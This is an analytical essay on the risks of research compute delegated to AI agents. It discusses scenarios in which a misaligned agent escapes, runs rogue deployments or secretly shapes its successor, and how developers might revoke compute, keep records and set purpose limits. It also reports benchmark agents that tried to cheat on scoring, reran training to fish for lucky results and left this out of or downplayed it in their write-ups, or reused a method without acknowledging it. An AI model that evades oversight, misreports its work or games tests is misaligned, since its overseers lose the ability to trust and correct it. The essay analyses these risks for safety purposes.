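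This explains why an AI that has already won would be patient. Patience is much riskier for an AI that has not yet won, because its developer may soon replace it with a model with different goals. Lifland accepted this, and said an AI probably has the strongest case for escape when it cannot align its successor to itself. An AI might also have to escape if another company had aligned AI systems that could prove it was misaligned.

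Filan then asked why Agent-4 should find it easy to align a successor when humans find it so hard. Lifland replied that Agent-4 puts in perhaps a thousand times as much effort as human researchers could, and that copying goals a model already has may be easier than instilling new ones. He was uncertain about the second point, which matters because an agent that could do useful experiments but couldn't reliably shape the next model would have much less reason to wait. The argument for patience therefore applies best to very capable systems, and developers will probably give research budgets to less capable ones first.

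### Which premises are weakest

The full case depends on all four premises and on the agents being misaligned in a way that leads them to plan ahead. Its proponents are fairly confident about premise 1 but less sure of the amount of compute in premise 2. In AI 2027, that amount comes from the part of the forecast that Dean called a best guess.

Supporters of premise 3, that humans will stop choosing each job, expect this to happen soon but do not think it has happened in general. Pistillo and colleagues write that developers have handed over decision-making less than any other function. The exceptions they give are early signs, such as an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and people chose only the direction.

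Lifland also said he was "generally confused about the chance that alignment would go well", and that AI 2027 made its systems misaligned largely because this was the team's median view at the start. He recalled giving the particular goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Misalignment could still be likely, since an AI could have many other harmful goals, but readers cannot judge from the scenario how likely it is.

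Premise 4, that an agent can use the compute for other purposes, is probably the weakest. Redwood Research's doubts about viability apply most directly to an agent that tries to use a large part of a company's compute in secret. The argument for waiting avoids this difficulty, because an agent that does its assigned research and quietly influences the next model doesn't need to divert any compute. But in that version the danger comes mainly from the agent's role in training its successor, and an agent with a modest budget could have that role. The size of the grant still matters, because it determines how capable the successor becomes, and a larger grant gives a misaligned agent more reason to stay. It is much less clear that the largest grant would also be the most dangerous.

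## The case that research compute is a limited and revocable grant

A research agent doesn't own the chips it uses, and the developer can switch off both the chips and the agent. This is the most obvious reason to think the danger is limited. Sceptics can also point out that the developer grants the compute for a particular purpose, that other automated systems already direct more money, and that human institutions will probably slow any AI system's effects on the world.

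### Withdrawing the compute

A developer can withdraw an agent's compute in several ways, which differ in how much they disrupt other work. Cancelling a job ends one program, but the agent can submit another. Cutting the agent's quota to zero prevents new jobs from starting. Revoking its credentials, the keys and passwords that give it access to a system, also shuts it out of stored code and model weights. Cutting the power stops every machine in the building, including those other people are using.

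The agent itself normally runs on chips the developer controls. An employee who loses access to the company's accounts can still plan a next move, but an agent stops thinking when the developer stops running it. A cloud company can often cut off the compute too. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A cloud company could disconnect the machines if a developer lost control of them, although it would know less than the developer about what the jobs were for and would normally have a contract to keep them running.

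OpenAI's restrictions on Astra quickly freed many GPUs for other models, which suggests that developers can withdraw compute at a large scale. But OpenAI knew what problem to look for. A developer has no reason to withdraw compute from an agent that appears to be doing its job, so effective revocation depends on the developer's ability to notice a problem.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* provides some of the best evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

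In early 2026, a developer that found a rogue deployment could probably have ended it, which supports the sceptics. But METR expected that within months rogue deployments could plausibly be substantially more robust. The companies could also redact private information or leave the exercise without public notice, so a compulsory inspection might have found more.

A deployment that uses a small share of a developer's compute can still involve a lot of hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. 0.1% of that is 1,700, over a hundred times as many chips as SkyPilot's agent had. The developer would have to distinguish such a deployment from ordinary waste, such as the many jobs that fail because of program errors.

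Withdrawing compute also affects only future use. The developer gets its chips back, but if the agent has already used them to influence the next model, the developer must find and undo that influence separately.

Withdrawal may also become expensive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's prospectus to mean that its core business plan is recursive self-improvement and that it will lose to its rivals without it. A company that believed this would want strong evidence before it took its agents off research. It would also still be paying for the chips. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's bill for chips and infrastructure from July to September 2026 at just under $10 billion, or almost $110 million a day. If agents directed half of that compute, suspending them would leave over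 $50 million of compute a day without its usual use.

The Astra case suggests that a developer can find other uses for much of the compute, but OpenAI had other models it was willing to train. If a developer came to suspect the model behind all its research agents, it might have no replacement. Its human researchers would then have to take the work back, and they might by then be too few, or too far removed from the details, to do so quickly. So revocation probably offers the most protection early on, while people can still do the research without the agents.

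### Purpose limits and records

A developer that grants compute for research can see much of how an agent uses it. Besides the scheduler's records of each job, the developer can keep the code, the results and the agent's written reasoning. This makes compute easier to track than money. A company may never learn what a recipient did with a payment, but a compute job stays on a known machine until it ends.

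The results belong to the developer too. If an agent trains a better model, the company owns the weights and decides whether to release them. The agent is like an astronomer granted a hundred nights on a large telescope, who controls an expensive instrument for a while but cannot sell the nights or keep the telescope. The observatory could also tell from its log if the astronomer had used the nights to look at something else.

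Computing records are less revealing. A scheduler's log doesn't show what a job is for, and even the full code may leave this unclear. An agent that trains a small model to hide its reasoning from a monitor might be testing the monitor or making a first attempt to evade it, and the code could be identical in both cases. Alignment research often requires experiments that would look alarming out of context. Chen and colleagues' agents, for example, needed deceptive models to look for ways to make models less deceptive. A failed experiment isn't suspicious either, because researchers explore when they don't know what will work.

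A developer can make the purpose clearer by restricting the task, as Chen and colleagues did with their monitor and their fixed half hour of training. This works best when the task has a single score, because a reviewer can ask whether a job was a reasonable attempt to improve that score. It works less well for open questions, such as why a model behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching, because competent researchers may disagree about which experiments are relevant. The developer would therefore have to loosen its limits as agents took on more exploratory research, where they would also have the most discretion over compute.

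Records are more useful once somebody suspects a problem. An investigator could look through months of one agent's jobs and find a pattern that no single job would show. But the records must be complete, the agent must not be able to edit them, and somebody must still notice a reason to start looking.

Owning the results protects a company less than it seems to, because the most dangerous result may be one the company is eager to use. In AI 2027, OpenBrain would legally own Agent-5, but ownership would not make Agent-5 serve OpenBrain's interests. Purpose limits and records therefore help much less against an agent that subtly distorts its assigned research than against one that diverts compute to plainly unrelated work.

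### Rival candidates for the largest grant

Whether research compute would be the largest resource ever granted to an AI system depends on whether one measures a grant by the dollars the system directs, the chips it uses or controls, or how freely it can choose what to do with them.

Advertising systems allocate far more money than AI systems that automate research. When somebody opens a page with ad space, software estimates how likely each candidate ad is to lead to a click or a sale, weighs this against what the advertiser will pay, and chooses a winner in a fraction of a second. Meta's Advantage+ also uses AI to choose the audience, place the ads and optimise the budget, according to PPC Land, a news site about online advertising. Advantage+ revenue reached an annual rate of over $75 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $60 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

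Meta's total advertising revenue that quarter was $59.4 billion, according to MediaPost's *Meta Boosts Advertising In Q2, Tries To Reassure Investors On AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts revenue from Google's search business, which makes most of its money from ads, at $63.35 billion. The table converts these amounts to annual rates and compares them with spending on compute.

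| Spending | Annual rate | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Google's search business | $253 billion | Third quarter of 2026 |
| All advertising on Meta | $238 billion | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Advertising through Advantage+ | $75 billion | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Experiments at AI 2027's leading company | $64 billion | Forecast for late 2027 |
| All compute at OpenAI | $50 billion | Commitment for 2026 |
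| All compute and infrastructure at Anthropic | $40 billion | Third quarter of 2026 |

The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic include compute that people direct and compute that serves customers, so the amount agents direct must be smaller. Even if Dean's forecast for AI 2027 came true and agents chose every experiment, they would direct less money than Advantage+ already does. But Josh You estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold each year, whereas revenue through Advantage+ grew by a quarter in about nine months. If both trends continued and agents came to direct most research, they could direct more money than Advantage+ within a couple of years.

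Trading systems are harder to rank because they use the same money repeatedly. A program that replaces a $10 million portfolio ten times a day buys $100 million of shares daily, but it never directs more than $10 million at once. An agent can use a GPU-hour only once. Total trading volume therefore overstates the size of the grant, and the firm's capital is a fairer measure.

Counting chips gives a less clear answer. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 about half of its AI compute ran the systems that recommend posts and ads. If that share still held, these systems used more than a million H100-equivalents. Even if half of OpenAI's chips had been running experiments at the time, and agents had chosen every experiment, the agents would have directed only about 850,000. But a recommender runs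 on its chips without deciding what they do, much as a research agent runs on the chips that supply its inference. Meta's recommenders would therefore hardly count if the measure were chips to which an AI system can assign work.

The same distinction applies to models that serve customers, which may well use more compute than research agents need for their own reasoning, but not necessarily more than research as a whole. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026. Most of the bill went to research and development, which also includes final training runs and experiments chosen by people rather than agents. If research took about two thirds of the bill, agents would have had to direct roughly half of that research compute to match the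 compute that served customers.

Customers also divide their compute among a huge number of tasks. Google's Gemini app alone has a billion users, according to Xinhua, and a model answering one of them can't use the chips serving the others. This is a good reason not to treat all customer use as a single grant, but research agents should be counted the same way. If a thousand agents each have a small quota, none holds a large budget unless they can pool their quotas or one of them divides compute among the rest.

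The strongest argument that research compute is the largest grant is the freedom of choice it gives an AI system. An advertising system chooses among ads that people have written, for products they want to sell, with budgets they have set. It could spend billions of dollars, but only on advertising. A research agent with a delegated budget can write a new program and run it, and the program might train another AI system.

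A compute budget is in some ways more limited than money. An agent with only a compute quota cannot directly pay a supplier or hire somebody, as an agent with a bank account could. It is also harder to rank grants by the freedom they give than by dollars or chips, because freedom has no obvious unit.

Sceptics are right that the claim about dollars is false today. People who worry about the grant would therefore do better to claim that research compute could become the largest general-purpose resource that an AI system can use at its own discretion. This is plausible, but it depends on developers granting real budgets and not just permission to run jobs.

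### Institutions and the pace of change

Even a very large and flexible compute grant might have limited effects if the rest of society changes slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new non-profit called the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) regard advanced AI as a transformative general-purpose technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit social transformation more than progress in capabilities will.

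Kapoor and colleagues place this view on a chart whose two axes are how seriously people take AI's transformative potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks to its effects. Many AI chief executives, and some of the industry's strongest critics, accept the potential but expect superintelligence to overcome the bottlenecks. Others treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues reject both positions. They value institutions as a source of stability but think those institutions need serious reform.

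Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. An enthusiast may predict that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases, and a critic may reply that clinical trials will still take years. They agree with the critic about the bottleneck, but also ask whether drug testing could become faster, perhaps by simulating some of it on computers, and how regulators would have to change.

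Applied to research compute, their argument suggests that a developer could make much faster progress in AI without the outside world changing as quickly. A misaligned system might face some of the same obstacles, since it too would need people, organisations and physical equipment to achieve most things. If so, people would have more time to notice a problem and withdraw the compute.

Kapoor and colleagues still take recursive self-improvement seriously, "precisely because" their model of progress differs from the one behind most forecasts of it. They want to test claims about it so that society has early warning. They argue that most existing tests use tasks whose success is easy to verify, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that frontier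 agents produced. They plan to repeat the test regularly with better models.

The rejections are good evidence that the agents in the test could not yet complete a whole research project to a professional standard. They are weaker evidence about whether developers will grant compute, because a developer can benefit from an agent that finds a better training method even if the agent couldn't write a publishable paper about it. Google DeepMind has apparently made such a grant already. But if agents remain much better at tasks with a clear score, developers will probably give them those tasks first, and purpose limits work best for such tasks.

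A more serious problem for the sceptics is that institutional bottlenecks apply mainly outside the developer. A hospital must persuade regulators, doctors and patients before it changes how it treats people, but an AI company can reorganise its research much faster, as Anthropic's rapid handover of work to Claude suggests. A misaligned system could therefore gain a great deal of influence inside a developer while most of society had barely changed. Some harmful actions, such as breaking into a hospital's computers, also don't need an institution's cooperation.

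Critics also doubt that past technologies are a good guide. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that people need to recognise how great the changes from superintelligent AI may be. Narayanan and Kapoor did allow for large effects, since their examples of normal technologies included electricity and the internet. But neither of those technologies could do research on its own successors, so their history offers little evidence about how fast a company could change if its AI systems did such research.

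Kapoor and colleagues favour a broad range of defences rather than relying on slow institutions alone for safety. Alignment is only one part of that range, and they call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected part. Resilience would help if a developer failed to notice that an agent was misusing its compute, because hospitals, banks and other targets would be harder to damage. It would do less to stop a misaligned agent from shaping the next model, because that could happen entirely inside the company.

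## How much compute research agents use now and how well they spend it

Most of the dispute concerns compute that research agents may direct in future. The best figures on their current use are OpenAI's measurements of its own agents, published on 6 September and 18 November 2026. These agents use a lot of inference compute, and the amount is growing very fast. How much experimental compute they direct is still unknown. Outside tests suggest that agents use small budgets well but large ones much less well.

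### What OpenAI's researchers use

OpenAI values its researchers' use of coding agents at API prices, the list prices it charges outside customers, and ranks the researchers by daily use. The median researcher is in the middle of the ranking, and a researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than 90% of colleagues do.

| Daily use per researcher | Mid-August 2026 | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
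| Median | over $600 | about $1,480 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | about $11,200 | $23,000 |

The October figures come from OpenAI's second report, as summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The September figures follow from the growth rates in the same summary, 62% in a month at the median and 105% at the 90th percentile. Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found a similar pace. The growth began well before August. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the median user in its research department produced 56 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025.

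Use measured in dollars can rise without agents doing more work. If a researcher switches to a model that costs twice as much per token and asks it for the same things, measured use doubles. OpenAI acknowledged this and listed greater activity, more expensive models, and changes in model behavior and the surrounding software as possible causes of the increase.

The figures are also easy to misread. A tenth of researchers used more than $23,000 a day, although *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) put their use at "up to $23,000 a day". OpenAI counts everybody in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, so the median for those who train models could be quite different.

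OpenAI's second measure divides the total hours that agents run by eight to get agent-workdays, then compares the result with the days people work. The agents' total was below the human total before June, but by mid-August agents were doing 3.1 workdays for each human workday. For 1,000 people working eight hours each, that ratio would mean 24,800 hours of agent time a day. Running time doesn't measure output, although the ratio may sound like three additional researchers for each person, as Jungco (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. An agent that spends six hours on a bug adds more to the total than one that fixes the bug in ten minutes.

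The number of experiments per active experimenter is more relevant to a compute budget. In August it was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But the number doesn't reflect the size of each experiment, and growth in OpenAI's compute may explain part of the rise. The average also excludes people who run no experiments, so it can rise just because light users stop running them.

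OpenAI has published some evidence of what the agents do. It sorted their output tokens into six phases of AI research, from deciding what to work on and where to allocate resources, through design, coding, running and analysis, to communicating the results. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January. It had grown by August, and technical help and monitoring of training runs had also grown notably. High-level planning was still a very small fraction of the tokens.

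This suggests that people were still making most of the large decisions about resources in August. But token counts are a poor measure of decision-making, because choosing the size of an experiment takes very few tokens. Agents could be taking over much of the compute allocation even if planning stayed a tiny part of their output.

### A lower bound on the inference

OpenAI's October figures give a lower bound on its agents' compute use. Suppose there are 1,000 researchers. The top 100 each use at least $23,000 of compute a day, or $2.3 million in total. The next 400 each use at least the median of $2,400, adding $960,000. Even if the other 500 use none, the total is at least $3.26 million a day, or about $815 million over a year of 250 working days.

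The true figure per 1,000 researchers is probably well above this. Most of the top 100 use more than the minimum for their group, the bottom 500 certainly use something, and applying October's rate to a full year leaves out all later growth. But list prices include whatever margin OpenAI charges its customers, so the company spends less than $815 million on the chips that run this inference.

OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and the lower bound of $815 million is 1.6% of that. Dean's forecast for AI 2027 predicted that a leading developer would use 4% of its compute to run AI researchers in 2026, which would be $2 billion for OpenAI. The lower bound is compatible with his estimate, though a proper comparison would need the number of researchers and the real cost of the inference.

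The $815 million pays for the agents' own reasoning and code writing, so none of it is a delegated compute budget. The experiments they launch use additional compute, and OpenAI has not said how much in either dollars or GPU-hours.

### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI also estimates how often agents complete the tasks that researchers give them. An AI classifier examines the sessions to judge the outcomes, and OpenAI groups the tasks by how long it thinks a person would need. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

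Agents succeed at six-hour tasks more often than their success rate on three-hour tasks would predict. If a six-hour task were two three-hour tasks in a row, and agents succeeded at each one independently 46% of the time, they would complete both about 21% of the time, but they succeeded 35% of the time. Either agents recover from some of their mistakes, which would weaken Downey's warning about errors that compound over many steps, or researchers choose long tasks that suit agents.

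OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign, which could bias the trend in either direction. People who trust their agents more will probably give them harder work, which lowers the success rate, but they also learn which tasks to avoid, which raises it. OpenAI's September report also left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. If those were mostly failures, the published rates would be too high.

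The kind of task matters even more than its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Good monitoring helps anyone who manages compute stop a broken run early, but it is a much narrower skill than choosing which runs should get compute.

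People still often intervene in the longer tasks. OpenAI reported in September that, over the previous six months, more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. An intervention might be a brief correction or a complete change of plan, so the count is a poor measure of how much the person added.

Researchers seem to value this combination highly. In a survey for the November report, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep the best coding agents, or 40% of its headcount. Taken literally, the first answer means that a team with agents and 70% of its compute would do at least as well as a team with all its compute and no agents, which would make the agents worth as much as a 43% increase in compute, approximately. But the question was hypothetical, and it was about agents that assist people, who could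 still decide how to use the remaining 70%.

### METR's expenditure horizon

OpenAI's success rates don't account for cost, and an agent that succeeds by running hundreds of unnecessary experiments may be a poor choice to receive a large budget. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which includes the cost of both inference and experiments. It is the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers would improve a system by the same amount.

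On a graph of improvement against money spent, the human curve rises at a fairly steady rate, because people keep finding new ideas at roughly the same cost. The agent's curve rises steeply and then flattens, because the agent finds the easy improvements quickly and has trouble with the rest. The curves cross at the expenditure horizon, the budget above which people achieve more than the agent for the same money.

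Running the agent a second time may not help much. METR compares research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches will quickly pick all the apples there, leaving none that another copy of the same agent can reach.

A developer should stop paying for the agent's work before spending reaches the horizon. Suppose an agent achieves a 1% improvement for $500 and then finds nothing more, while people need $2,500 for each 1%. The curves cross at $2,500, when people catch up, but anything spent on the agent beyond the first $500 achieves nothing. The developer would do best to give the agent $500 and put the rest of its money, including the $2,000 saved, into human research.

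METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. Prime Intellect's agents worked on a version of the same contest.

To estimate the cost of human labor, METR interviewed two prolific contributors. They had spent roughly 140 hours on six records that together made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model read the code for other records and estimate the effort behind them, then raised those estimates because they were lower than the contributors' own. This gave about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, 16 hours cost $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

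METR then ran six AI agents, each using a different model, starting from a record set in March 2026. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had continuous access to 32 H100s. METR kept the timer and the scoring out of the agents' reach because agents in earlier versions of the test had tried to cheat. It also reran the solutions many times, since training times vary and a single fast run may be luck.

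The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, the oldest models, made no real progress. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, for a horizon of $2,300, and Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster, for a horizon of $3,300. Some of these gains were brittle. For instance, one of Opus 4.8's changes kept training going past the planned schedule until the model only just reached the target. The contest's maintainer called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" and judged that only 50% to 60% of the two models' improvement was worth adopting.

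Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks the agents ran too many, probably because they always had chips available. The two contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on compute for all their records, about 25 in total, and did most of that work on a single chip. A single agent run cost more than that and achieved about as much as one or two human records. Because the agents' main expense was compute and people's was their time, agents compare worse with people when chips are scarce.

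The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If people needed $10,000 for each 1%, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $14,400, and if they needed $1,000, it would be $120. METR expects the ranking of the models to be more reliable than the dollar amounts. It also thinks a more economical setup would lower the agents' costs without greatly changing their horizons or the largest gain they could reach. The contest is one small problem that many people had already worked on, so agents might do better on parts of a developer's system that nobody has optimised.

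In METR's runs, agents spent between $2.30 and $9 on experiments for every dollar of inference. At those ratios, $815 million of inference at OpenAI would come with between $1.9 billion and $7.3 billion of experiments a year. The true amount could be well below this range, because OpenAI's agents also do a lot of ordinary coding that launches no experiments.

METR's results also no longer measure the best agents, because Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra.

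### Rediscovering a training method

The NanoGPT contest rewards small improvements to an existing program. Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can make a machine learning discovery by itself, from the first idea to the final analysis. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a first round in which agents had to find a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. The standard for success was a real paper that neither model had seen, which introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

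GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours, more than 20 times what SkyPilot's agent used. At SkyPilot's price of about $2.30 per GPU-hour, each budget would cost close to $7,000. The agents had no internet access and had to beat a strong existing method. Epoch AI then compared their gains with those of SDPO.

Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to matching SDPO. Sol's gave 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but it also made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and leaving out gains from outside the task's rules. Even this gain seemed to come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

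Both agents nevertheless reported success. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described these reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both agents also described their new mechanisms at length, although the mechanisms had very little effect. Owen and Bye are unsure whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion. Either way, 3,000 GPU-hours have been used and a person must still check the work, so the difference hardly matters to a developer deciding on a budget.

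Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but none matched its result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, without acknowledging it, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 did not match the result either, even though Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. The agents therefore struggled not only to come up with an idea but also to carry it out, which takes careful experiments.

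InnovationEval is a harsh comparison in that Epoch AI chose a paper that had succeeded, while many human projects with the same compute produce nothing worth publishing. A fairer test might give several research teams the same 3,000 GPU-hours each and count how many found something as good. One task also can't show how agents would do on others, although Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports a similar outcome from a broader test. All five models fell below the target on 25 machine learning research problems, with 12 hours and access to H100s.

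### Choosing experiments with less compute

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports a more favourable result. It measured how well AI models choose experiments and learn from the results, which is the skill that a compute budget requires. A Researcher agent described each experiment and interpreted the results, and a Coder agent wrote and ran the code. The Coder was the same model every time, so differences in coding ability did not affect the comparison.

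The eight tasks included selecting training data and adapting a trained model to a new purpose. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who worked through the same Coder with the same budget but could not use AI to design their experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard.

The main score is a compute multiplier. If the expert reaches a given result in 40 hours and the model reaches it in 20, the model has a multiplier of two. Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, so on average it would have matched an expert's 40 hours in a little over 17. Each of its attempts also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few tasks. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, though even the low end would put the model slightly ahead of the best expert.

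The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, ignoring the compute they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. So models are getting much quicker at reaching results an expert can reach, while the best result they can reach with the whole budget improves more slowly. METR's curves showed a similar pattern of fast early gains and slow later ones.

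Differences in setup probably explain much of the apparent conflict between TasteVal and InnovationEval. TasteVal's tasks have a clear score and give quick feedback, and its budget is 40 hours on one chip. InnovationEval allowed 75 times as much compute on a more open-ended problem. Owen and Bye's main comparison also used older models and required the agents to do their own coding. Jaffe and Sherburn found no cheating in the final submissions of the current leading models, perhaps because monitors checked each exchange between the two agents and the Researcher could not see the test score.

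Because the experiments ran one after another, a multiplier of two means only that a better Researcher reached the same score in half the time on the same chip. It would not necessarily reach that score in the same time with half the chips, because an agent that runs many experiments at once has fewer chances to learn from each result before choosing the next. A developer that gives an agent a thousand chips is mostly giving it the means to run many experiments at once or a few very large ones, and TasteVal did not test either case.

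### Google DeepMind's October report

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. If agents already spent compute much better than people, the companies that use them most should be improving their models faster. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and greater organisational investment.

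Agents may have contributed even though the index held steady. Progress might have slowed without them as easy improvements ran out, and such an index lags behind the research. But the report suggests that a company can automate most of its coding without visibly faster progress. This fits the view that experiments, and the compute they need, limit progress once code is easy to produce.

The situation may be changing, or may differ between companies. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported in late November that Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. METR has estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. OpenAI wrote in September that the overall pace of progress probably won't match its figures for code and experiments.

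### Whether agents have earned large budgets

Developers currently have good reason to give agents many small compute budgets, but little reason to give one agent a large budget for an open-ended project. When results can be scored reliably and an experiment takes minutes or hours, the best agents choose experiments about as well as experts do, at a much lower cost. When given thousands of GPU-hours and a less definite goal, they have mostly repeated known ideas and reported noise as progress.

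Misleading reports also waste more compute as budgets grow. Developers usually try an idea at small scale, then repeat it with more compute if it looks promising. An agent that mistakes a lucky run for a discovery can waste both the small experiment and the larger ones that follow. Until agents report their failures reliably, a person has to check their results before each increase in scale, which takes up some of the time that automation was supposed to save.

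Small budgets can still add up to a lot of compute. METR's horizon applies to one problem at a time, and a frontier developer has very many problems. If agents could usefully spend $1,000 on each of 10,000 problems, they would spend $10 million in total. They could do this again whenever a new model changed the problems or gave the agents new abilities. Premise 2, that research needs very large amounts of compute, could therefore hold for agents as a group well before it made sense to give any one of them a large budget.

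Developers can give agents compute before agents spend it better than people do. Prime Intellect supplied its agents with idle chips, which cost little extra to use, and a company short of researchers may accept wasteful experiments in exchange for speed. Kavukcuoglu said that agents controlled a share of Google DeepMind's compute only about a month after the company had reported no significant speed-up from AI.

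## How research compute compares with the compute an outsider can rent

If AI agents directed 1% of OpenAI's research compute in 2026, they would control roughly $250 million to $360 million worth of compute over the year. That is close to what METR (2024) thought AI agents outside any developer could earn from email scams and spend on rented chips. So agents inside a developer may have more compute than agents outside it, but only if they direct more than a very small share of the developer's research compute. The comparison also depends on how much compute developers devote to research and how much an outsider can rent.

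### What developers spend on research compute

Developers rarely publish how they divide their compute. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from press reports of documents that the company had shown investors that September. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The last figure was only one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed that the period was two years, which put the actual spending at $2 billion. Including training, research compute therefore came to about $5 billion of a total of nearly $7 billion.

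The two-year assumption doesn't affect the share much. Research would have taken 69% of the total if OpenAI had spent only the $1 billion, and 80% if it had spent $4 billion. A bigger problem is that the documents relied on projections for the last quarter of the year. They also presumably left out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

Final training runs took 9.6% of the $5 billion, or about $480 million. Epoch AI estimated the cost of training GPT-4.5 from the likely number of chips (40,000 to 100,000 H100s), the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the hourly price per chip ($1.50 to $3). For example, running 60,000 chips for 120 days at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $350 million.

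MiniMax and Z.ai spent far less. Denain and Wu put their research compute at $141 million and $216 million over a year, so the shares spent on final runs, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, come to about $32 million and $27 million. MiniMax's higher share may be due to its Hailuo video models. Without Hailuo's training runs, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, but this understates the share for its other models because the total still includes other spending on Hailuo.

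More recent figures show much larger totals.

| Developer and period | All compute | Research compute | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $7 billion | about $5 billion | about 70% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $16 billion | about $9 billion | roughly half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $4.1 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | over $6 billion | over two thirds |

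The $9 billion is a projection from Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Anthropic's figures for 2025 are also projections, which Epoch AI took from press reports that December. The 2026 figures are firmer because they come from the company's filing to sell shares. The bill for the first half of 2025 was $2.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), so it nearly quadrupled in a year.

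OpenAI's research share seems to have fallen in 2025 as the company served more customers. Anthropic's may have risen, but the two estimates for Anthropic use different sources and perhaps different definitions.

If half of OpenAI's $50 billion commitment for 2026 goes to research, the same share as in 2025, its research compute will cost $25 billion. If the share returns to five sevenths, the cost will be about $36 billion. Anthropic's research spending may have reached a similar level. It spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September, and if research still took two thirds of that, research was costing it about $26 billion a year.

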